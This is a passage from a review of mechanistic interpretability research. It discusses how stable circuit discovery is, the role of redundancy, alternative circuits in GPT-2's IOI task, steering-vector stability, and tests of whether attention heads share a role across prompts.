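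The model does process rare tokens differently in one respect, which is that its prediction settles later. The researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer and found that it settled at 78% to 90% of the model's depth for rare tokens, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The cause is unclear, but the delay could come from a single copying mechanism that takes longer on rare tokens, a difference that would be hard to see in a map of edges.

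### Could the tests detect a different computation?

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their method on models that use two different computations. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. After the first cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. After the second, it has to ignore the earlier text and recall the answer from a table it memorised during training.

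Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. This confirmed, before any circuit extraction, that the rules depend on different components.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between datasets. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. When a circuit for one rule was tested on the other rule's prompts, it picked the right answer from the two rules' answers only 58% of the time.

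The method can therefore distinguish two routes that rely on different kinds of components. Rare and common tokens are unlikely to differ this much, so its sensitivity to small differences matters more. In the copying task, it had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

Some differences wouldn't affect the transfer test, as Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once. If rare tokens needed an edge at one position and common tokens needed it at another, a transferred circuit would still have it at both. When they checked token positions, they found slightly larger differences between bands than within them.

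An edge also carries a whole vector, so the same edge could carry different features for rare and common tokens. The experiment doesn't test for this. Franco and colleagues found such a difference in IOI, where a name mover head receives different signals for the two name orders.

The subject–verb agreement results extend the conclusion only a little. Circuits transferred at 94% to 99% efficiency, but circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, so there was hardly any band-specific structure whose function could be tested. Both tasks also use a single model family.

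### Redundancy

Redundancy probably explains why different circuits can have similar accuracy. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and either one is enough. While both are in place, removing one has little effect. ACDC tests A first and removes it if doing so worsens its metric by less than a threshold of 0.0006. If removing A worsens the metric by 0.0005 on one sample of prompts, ACDC removes A, and B then becomes essential and stays. If the figure is 0.0007 on another sample, ACDC keeps A and removes B. The two circuits contain different edges even though the model and its computation are the same.

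Importance scores from EAP-IG fit this explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that 59% to 84% of the edges selected in only one condition fell outside a top-scoring set of the same size as the circuit. ACDC's choices therefore differ mainly on borderline edges. These results show that extraction is unstable and that several circuits can pass the same tests. Showing that the full model has several independent routes would still require ablating the alternative circuits separately and together.

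Alternative circuits can be almost completely separate. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for them deliberately, using IOI in GPT-2 small. They looked for sheaves, which are circuits that still work when all other edges are set to zero. Their method gives each edge $e$ an adjustable score $l_e$. After finding one sheaf $R$, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the same edges:

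$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, and $\sigma(l_e)$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the search favours keeping the edge.

The search found two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the correct name above the other name on every prompt, yet they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, for an index of 0.019. Chen and colleagues also report a series of 20 sheaves whose set of shared edges kept shrinking, and a working sheaf with only three edges. A new search excluding any one of these three edges still found good sheaves.

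A circuit that does the task may therefore not be the only one. Chen and colleagues also argue that several mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model, unlike IOI's backup heads, which take over after an ablation. One of their results counts against this. When they removed the first sheaf and kept all other edges, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the remaining model still contained 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges.

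Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or other edges stop the second sheaf from working. In both cases, the second sheaf doesn't work as a separate route in the full model once the first is removed. Choosing among more than 32,000 edges is also a form of training, so the search may find combinations that can do the task but that the model doesn't normally use.

### Stable steering vectors from unstable circuits

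Circuits can also differ without much changing an intervention based on them. In *CircuitSteer*, the steering vectors from two samples of examples had cosine similarities of at least 0.90, although the edges of the circuits they were based on differed more. The steering effect was also stable, with an average reduction in unwanted behaviour of 0.175 for toxic text (standard deviation 0.011) and 0.073 for sycophancy (standard deviation 0.003).

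Each vector is an average of feature directions, so replacing one feature with another that has a similar direction barely changes the vector. The method also keeps only edges between features whose directions are at least slightly aligned, which makes such replacements more likely.

The vectors were much less stable when the researchers kept the examples of unwanted behaviour and changed only the harmless ones. For sycophancy, a new set of harmless examples from the same source gave an edge overlap of 0.20 and a cosine similarity of 0.45, and the steering effect fell from 0.070 to 0.014. For toxic text, using unrelated web pages as the harmless examples gave an edge overlap of 0.07, but the cosine similarity was 0.60 and the effect fell only from 0.167 to 0.118.

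These edges connect features that are active together and have similar directions. The method doesn't test whether one feature influences the other, so the stable vectors show that an intervention is repeatable but don't show that the model computes the same way.

### Circuits that fail on different prompts

Mahale argues that alternative circuits are not interchangeable. He compared IOI circuits of equal size, and his short statements about their size and dominant layers differed for 27% of pairs. The rate for random circuits was 42%, so circuit discovery is more stable than chance.

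Pooling circuits of all sizes gives a misleading comparison between discovered and random circuits, because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component and so always lead to the same statement. In the pooled results, the discovered circuits look less stable than the random ones, at 73% against 68%.

To compare what the circuits do, Mahale recorded whether each one answered each prompt correctly. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance:

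$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were independent. Kappa was 0.0146, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right gave almost no information about the other. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and can't be different versions of one mechanism.

Two circuits can transfer perfectly and still have a kappa of zero, because kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose each circuit is right on 95% of prompts, under both its own condition and the other's, and their errors are independent. They agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of prompts, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance. Both circuits could still contain the same main computation, with the errors coming from the edges that each one lacks.

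Many of Mahale's circuits also perform poorly. Average accuracy ranges from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on circuit size, and 0.51 is close to chance if the task is only to choose between two names. Circuits that perform at chance can't show whether working circuits are interchangeable. But low accuracy doesn't explain the whole result, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including those with high accuracy.

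Differences in test prompts may also have lowered kappa. The random seed determined which prompts were sampled, and Mahale doesn't say whether circuits from different seeds were tested on the same prompts. If they weren't, about four-fifths of the pairs would compare verdicts on unrelated prompts. The remaining pairs could then have an average kappa of about 0.07, which is still low.

The two studies may have found similar results. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue for functional equivalence partly because, in models above 70M parameters, their circuits agree on 78% to 93% of individual prompts. But those circuits are right on 88% to 96% of prompts on average, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% even if their errors were independent. Kappa may therefore be close to zero in their data too.

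If so, the data don't conflict, and the disagreement is about what counts as the same function. Average accuracy transfers between circuits, but success on a particular prompt may not. Prompts the full model gets wrong would be a useful test, because a circuit that captures the model's computation should fail on them too. IOI is a poor task for this, since GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on fewer than 1% of the standard prompts.

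### Does a shared head have the same role?

The opposite mistake is to infer from a head's presence in two maps that it does the same job in both. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied the evidence that researchers use to assign such roles. He looked at attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. He ran four tests:

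1. Ablate the head and check whether this damages one type of prompt more than the others.
2. Check whether a simple classifier can read the type of task or the requested operation from the head's output.
3. After the ablation, restore the head's original output on the same prompt and check whether performance recovers.
4. Insert the head's output from a prompt that requests a different operation, and check whether the model switches to that operation.

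Only the fourth test asks whether the head carries the operation in a form that works in another prompt. It needs several controls, because a patch can change the answer for other reasons. Suppose the target prompt asks for "9:00 minus 3 hours". These invented source prompts show the logic:

| Source prompt | Relation to the target | Likely explanation if the patch has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 plus 3 hours | Different operation | The head may carry the operation |
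| Take 1 hour from 8:00 | Same operation, different wording | The head carries general context |
| 4:00 plus 2 hours | Same answer, different operation | The head supports a particular answer |
| 9:00 minus 3 hours | Identical prompt | Patching itself disturbs the model |

Quirke also used random changes of matched size as controls. A patch counts as transferring the operation only if its effect is clearly larger than that of the controls and it changes which answer the model prefers.

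In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on clock-time prompts and by at most 0.486 on other types. Restoring the output of the most important head at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. This head probably carries broad information about the prompt rather than addition specifically. When Quirke moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control source prompt with the same operation as the target produced a rise of 1.338.

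In the main results, eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests with repair at the prompt tokens, but all eight failed the fourth. Five had almost no effect or a negative one, and the other three had effects no larger than those of the controls. The full set of controls covered only about eight of the 15 model-task combinations.

A head can be essential for a task without doing anything specific to it. In Qwen, one head was by far the most important on the arithmetic prompts, but restoring its output at the prompt tokens repaired only 2% of the damage. The model needed it mainly while producing the answer, and further tests showed that its effect wasn't specific to arithmetic.

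The failed transfers don't prove that the heads carry no operation. To check that the method could work, Quirke inserted a function vector into Qwen on prompts that didn't specify the task, and success rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite task, which is the harder condition under which the heads were tested. In small models trained for the purpose, a similar intervention overrode the requested operation in one of three training runs, but it acted on the residual stream rather than a single head.

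This difference may explain why Yang and colleagues could transfer tasks with the outputs of lexical task heads, since their target prompts contained no competing instruction. A successful transfer with these controls is therefore good evidence that a head plays the same role in both prompts, but a failed transfer is inconclusive.
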